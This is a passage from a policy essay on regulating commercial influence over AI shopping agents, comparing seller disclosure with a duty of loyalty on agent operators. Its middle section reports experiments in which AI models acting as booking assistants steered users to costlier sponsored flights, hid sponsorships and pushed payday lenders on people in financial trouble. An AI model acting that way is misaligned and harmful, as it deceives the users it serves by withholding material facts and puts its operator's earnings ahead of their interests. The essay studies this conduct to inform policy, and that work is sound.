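| Review site, as operator of the seller agent | Covered directly | Not covered | Hard to enforce |
| Marketplace | Covered only if the purchase can be traced to the site | Covered directly | Covered on the same condition |
| Nobody (voluntary standard) | Covered if the site takes part | Covered if the marketplace takes part | Covered if the site takes part |

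The fryer maker knows what it pays, can refuse to pay sites that hide the payment, and can send test buyers to check. The FTC's order against Lord & Taylor took the same approach, requiring the company to instruct and monitor its influencers. But the maker isn't in the conversation, and it may not know every site that joins its affiliate programme. It also can't disclose that the site earns only 3% on a rival's fryer.

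The review site knows both rates, and its agent can state them in the same message as the recommendation. The operator is therefore the best party to bear the main duty, although there are many small operators and their payments are hard to detect. Lawmakers would also have to stop intermediaries from removing the disclosure. The AI Labeling Act offers a model. Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026) reports that the bill would require visible and machine-readable labels on AI-generated content and ban large platforms from removing them. An equivalent rule for advertising would protect the commission sentence and the data field on their way to the buyer agent.

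The marketplace can easily disclose the position it sold. It could also disclose some hidden commissions at checkout. If the buyer agent arrives through an affiliate link, the marketplace could tell it that the referring site will earn $11 from the order. The agent would already have compared the fryers, but it could still check the $89 model again before paying. The marketplace wouldn't know about a flat fee that the maker had paid directly to the site.

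A voluntary disclosure standard could spread across borders quickly and would not compel anyone to speak. The sites with the most to hide would stay out, unless several popular buyer agents refused to rely on recommendations that lacked a disclosure. Existing law against false statements would make the standard partly enforceable against sites that joined.

Combining these approaches would work better than using any one alone. The review site would disclose its commissions, the fryer maker would be liable if it paid the site without requiring disclosure, and the marketplace would be responsible for the positions it sells. American endorsement guidance already divides responsibility among endorsers, advertisers and intermediaries in a similar way. A voluntary standard could define the common data field, so the law wouldn't have to prescribe a format that engineers might replace within a year.

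## Would a duty of loyalty on the buyer's agent work better?

Lawmakers could impose a duty of loyalty on the company that runs the buyer's agent instead of regulating the companies that try to influence it. This would work better than seller disclosure when the company running the agent earns money from the sale. It wouldn't replace seller disclosure, because a review site that hides its commission can mislead even a loyal agent.

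### Companies as fiduciaries

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, proposes treating the companies behind AI agents as fiduciaries. A fiduciary must put another person's interests ahead of its own within a particular relationship, as a lawyer must for a client. The duty would apply to the developer that trained the agent's model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. Putting the duty on the agent itself would be pointless because software has no money to pay damages.

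The companies would have four obligations:

1. Disclose any material commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees, affiliate deals or revenue sharing.
2. Make sure the agent doesn't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. Use the data that the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses.
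4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The second obligation matters most for advertising because it limits what the agent may do, not just what the company must reveal. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and that an agent's user may never see the options it rejected. Their example is a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. A court would still have to decide what "materially" means. An agent that buys the $110 fryer when a better one is available for $89 costs its user only $21, but the company could gain a lot if the agent did this a million times.

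The duty would apply only while an agent acts for a user, and only to the task the user delegated. Meta would owe it when Muse shops for a fryer, but presumably not when Instagram shows the same person an ad. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors that already have fiduciary duties, such as healthcare and finance, so an agent buying a fryer for a household might not be covered at first.

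They think the duty needs legislation. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship exists only if both sides agree to it and the agent acts "subject to the principal's control". Someone who uses Muse doesn't control Meta in that way, so American courts probably wouldn't impose the duty on their own.

Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect private lawsuits to be enough, because users can't see the steering and usually lose little from it. They would make companies report harmful incidents to the FTC, including cases where an agent books an expensive partner hotel. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require agent providers to register with the FTC and prohibit them from benefiting "to the detriment of the user".

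Incident reports seem better suited to accidents than to advertising. A company that takes fees from a hotel chain may not regard a booking at one of the chain's hotels as an incident. Investigators would probably need to see the company's fee records and test the agent themselves.

### What models do when their operator has sponsors

In the most relevant tests, Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington (*Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026) had 23 models from seven families act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The site earned commissions from some airlines, and its instructions encouraged, but did not strictly require, the assistant to favour those airlines.

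In the first experiment, a user asked for a flight and the assistant had two to choose from. The flights were comparable, but the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines couldn't explain the results. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In the second experiment, the user had asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. All the models sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. When they did, they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average, and left out the price in 21%. The researchers found no false statements about either flight.

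| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Failed to disclose sponsorship when suggesting an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

The last column averages the rates for richer and poorer users and for different reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five models to recommend the sponsored flight and the most likely not to disclose a sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast was the opposite. A regulator who tested only for disclosure would therefore have ranked the models' loyalty in almost the reverse order.

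The models also treated users differently according to their apparent wealth. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of well-off users and 49% of disadvantaged ones. To separate the user's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues then gave the models exact figures and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − expensive fare) / user's wealth + γ × commission rate × expensive fare

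α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the cost to the user, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. An extra $700 is a tenth of a $7,000 fortune but a hundredth of a $70,000 one, so a model with a positive β is less likely to recommend the sponsored flight to the poorer user. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission.

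*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the wealth and commission test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but if newer ones behave similarly, lawmakers couldn't make agents loyal by capping commissions, because a small commission might bias the advice as much as a large one.

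Telling a model to be loyal doesn't reliably work either. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended them more than 90% of the time. A company that wanted to fulfil a duty of loyalty would have to test its agent, not just instruct it to be loyal.

Both teams also told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when advising someone in financial trouble. Wu and colleagues told the models to do so only when it was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models in their results recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. These results support HAI's idea of starting with finance.

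The main models in these experiments have successors. A booking site's assistant also isn't quite a buyer's agent, because users may expect it to favour the site. The experiments tested what models do when given a sponsorship instruction, so they provide little evidence about an agent whose operator takes fees without telling the model.

### Secret commissions

The law already deals with human agents who take money from the other side. In England, such a payment is a secret commission if the agent owes the principal loyalty and the principal hasn't given fully informed consent. In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered commissions that lenders had paid car dealers for arranging customers' car loans.

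The court's reasoning can be put as three questions:

1. Did the person who took the payment owe the customer a duty of loyalty? According to the UK Supreme Court, a fiduciary owes "single-minded loyalty" and may not profit from the position without consent.
2. Did someone on the other side pay that person?
3. Did the customer consent after learning all the material facts?

The barristers' chambers Three Stone explains that both the payer and the recipient are liable if the answers are yes, yes and no. The customers lost on the first question because the car dealers owed them no such duty. One customer, Johnson, still won under a consumer credit statute. Casemine reports that his relationship with the lender was unfair because of an undisclosed commission of about 25% of the loan and an undisclosed tie between the dealer and the lender. The lender had to repay the commission with interest.

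An operator can't easily satisfy the third question with vague wording. EM Law (2025) describes a case in which the company Expert Tooling used a broker to arrange its electricity contracts. The company knew that the broker received a commission, but not how much it was, how the parties calculated it, or that the electricity price included it. The Court of Appeal held that the company hadn't given informed consent.

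Suppose a fryer maker pays a buyer agent's operator 8% of each sale, or $8.80 on the $110 model, and the maker of the $89 model pays nothing. It is uncertain whether the operator owes the user loyalty. A marketplace's own assistant resembles the car dealer, who was obviously trying to sell something. An independent agent that offers to search the whole market for its user is more like the electricity broker. Its operator might try to avoid the duty by writing in its terms of service that it also works for merchants, but legislation like HAI's could prevent that.

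If the operator does owe loyalty, saying "we may receive fees from merchants" wouldn't be enough. The operator would need to state on the approval screen that it earns $8.80 from this fryer, and whether the fee raises the price. That is more than a reviewer has to disclose under the FTC's Endorsement Guides. An agent that buys under a standing instruction has no approval screen, so its operator would have to get consent in advance, perhaps to a stated maximum fee. No court seems to have decided whether that would be enough.

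This body of law has two advantages over ordinary consumer law. English courts don't require the customer to prove that the payment changed the agent's advice, so it wouldn't matter that nobody can tell why a model chose a particular fryer. The fryer maker would also be liable, which would give it a reason to ask whether the operator has told its users about the payment.

But the law of secret commissions doesn't cover the review site's hidden $11 commission, even though the maker pays it for the same result, because the site hasn't promised to be loyal to the buyer.

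### Disclose the conflict or serve one side

The European Law Institute (ELI) compared two ways to handle an assistant's conflicts of interest in Principle 8 of its 2023 interim report. An assistant built into an online platform or a smart appliance serves the company that supplies it as well as the consumer. The supplier could clearly disclose this conflict, for example by telling people that the assistant considers only shops on its own platform and that others exist. Or the law could require every assistant to serve one side only. ELI preferred disclosure because the stricter rule might make it difficult for platforms and manufacturers to offer assistants at all. Article 12 of its final 2025 Model Rules also addresses conflicts of interest.

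Owens and Law (2026), of the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, favour the stricter approach in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. They compare AI agents to estate agents, who they say can't represent both the buyer and the seller of a house. However, some states, including California, allow an estate agent to represent both sides if both consent, which weakens the comparison. The California Department of Real Estate lists "full and complete disclosure of all material facts" among an agent's fiduciary duties.

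ELI's solution works better when an assistant searches a limited range than when payments affect its rankings. If an assistant says "This assistant searches only our shop", a person who dislikes that can use another one. "This assistant ranks fryers partly by what their makers pay us" is much harder to act on, because the person would have to work out which recommendation the payment had changed. People in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues mostly kept following a chatbot that labelled its sponsored recommendations, and Cain and colleagues found that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate more. Lawmakers could therefore allow an assistant to search a limited range if it discloses the limit, but prohibit it from choosing within that range based on fees.

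### What a loyal agent still can't know

Suppose the operator takes no fees and its agent tries only to find the best fryer. The review site's agent recommends the $110 model without disclosing its commission. Loyalty doesn't make the buyer's agent any better at telling which reviewers are paid, so it would give the recommendation too much weight.

Supporters of a loyalty duty could reply that the law should require a loyal agent to ask every reviewer about payments. That would help with careless agents, but the law would still need a rule against false answers.

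Asking for a comparison also helps less here than it did in the flight experiments. Maier and colleagues found that adding a short request to the user's message for a neutral table of all the flights, then the cheapest acceptable one, cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% across ten open models and eliminated them with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The request worked because price was the main difference and the assistant already had both prices. An agent can't put a fryer in the table if the review site never mentioned it, and a table of prices doesn't help much if the dispute is about which fryer cooks better.

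### How to measure loyalty

A regulator needs some way to tell a disloyal recommendation from a merely bad one. Maier and colleagues' replication shows that measurements of recommendations can depend heavily on the method used. They had three AI models classify the same 1,000 replies from the flight experiment. The share classified as recommending the sponsored flight was 47% with one model and 65% and 71% with the other two. In an earlier version of their software, one model had too little room to finish its reasoning, and the rate based on its classifications was only 4.7%.

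Sales figures aren't a good measure either. Owens and Law cite a statement by Walmart's chief executive that shoppers who use its assistant, Sparky, spend about 35% more than those who don't. Sparky may have persuaded them to spend more, or people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it.

An auditor could get a more reliable answer by changing only who pays. The auditor would give the agent the same request and the same fryers 200 times, with the maker of the $110 model paying the operator in half the runs and the maker of the $89 model paying in the other half. If the agent chose the $110 fryer in 60 of the 100 runs where its maker paid and in 35 of the other 100, the fee would be affecting its choice. The auditor wouldn't need to know which fryer is best or have another model interpret the agent's explanation, because the test compares only what the agent bought.

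This test wouldn't detect an agent that encourages people to buy a new fryer when their old oven is fine, or a preference that the developer trained into the model in return for an earlier payment. The auditor would also need the operator's cooperation to change the fees.

Owens and Law respond to the claim that loyalty is too hard to specify by arguing that if companies can't make sure their agents act in good faith, they have a reason not to deploy them. This is persuasive for an agent that manages someone's savings, but a ban seems excessive for one that buys kitchen appliances, because the law could instead prohibit the most measurable kinds of disloyalty and accept some uncertainty about the rest.

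### Paying for free assistants

Most people don't pay for their assistants. According to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers. If a loyalty duty cut off income other than subscriptions, companies might limit or withdraw their free services.

A duty of loyalty wouldn't have to ban advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes clearly labelled advertisements that platforms keep separate from the assistant's answers, such as those below ChatGPT's responses. A loyal agent could choose a fryer without regard to its advertisers and still show an advertisement beside the result. But an agent that shops in the background has few places to show the user an advertisement, so its operator is likely to prefer a fee on each sale.

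The operator could reduce the conflict of interest from such a fee by charging every merchant the same fixed amount per order. A 5% fee would earn it $5.50 on the $110 fryer and $4.45 on the $89 one, while a flat $5 fee would earn it the same on both, though the operator would still earn nothing without a sale.

According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), the price of using models of a given ability has also fallen sharply, so a free service needs less advertising income than before. But the paper adds that a better free service reduces what other users will pay to avoid advertising, so a company might not want its free agent to be as loyal as its paid one. If the law let companies charge for loyalty, the poorest users would be the most likely to end up with an overpriced fryer.

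### Substitutes or complements

| Situation | If sellers must disclose | If the buyer agent's operator must be loyal |
|---|---|---|
| A review site hides its commission, and the operator takes no fee | The agent can discount the recommendation | The agent may still believe it |
| The review site is honest, and the operator earns more on the $110 fryer | No effect on the operator's fee | The operator can't let the fee decide |
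| The review site and the operator both take money from the maker | Covers the site's commission | Covers the operator's fee |
| The brand's own agent promotes its fryer | Adds little, since its interest is obvious | The agent has to consider rival fryers |
| A marketplace's own assistant picks a fryer that paid for its position | Helps only if the user gets the disclosure | The payment can't decide the choice |
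| Someone runs an open-source agent on their own computer | The agent can discount paid recommendations | Little effect, since no operator takes a fee |

The duties complement each other in the first three situations because each covers a payment that the other misses. They also make each other easier to enforce. If the review site has to send a record of its $11 commission, the buyer agent's operator can't later say it didn't know about the payment. A duty of loyalty gives the operator a legal reason to use that record and pass it on to the person buying the fryer.

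Disclosure and a duty of loyalty come closest to being substitutes when one company both sells the placement and runs the assistant. Disclosing the payment to itself would be pointless, so the law has to make the company either tell the user or keep the payment from influencing the assistant's choice. Keeping the payment out is better when the assistant is choosing between fryers, but a notice to the user is probably enough if the only limit is that the assistant searches a single shop.

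If a legislature could pass only one duty, it might reasonably start with loyalty in finance and healthcare, where bad advice can do serious harm and professionals already owe similar duties. The choice is less clear for ordinary shopping. Regulators could supervise a few large operators more easily than thousands of review sites, but those operators, though loyal to their users, would still pass on recommendations that someone else had paid for.
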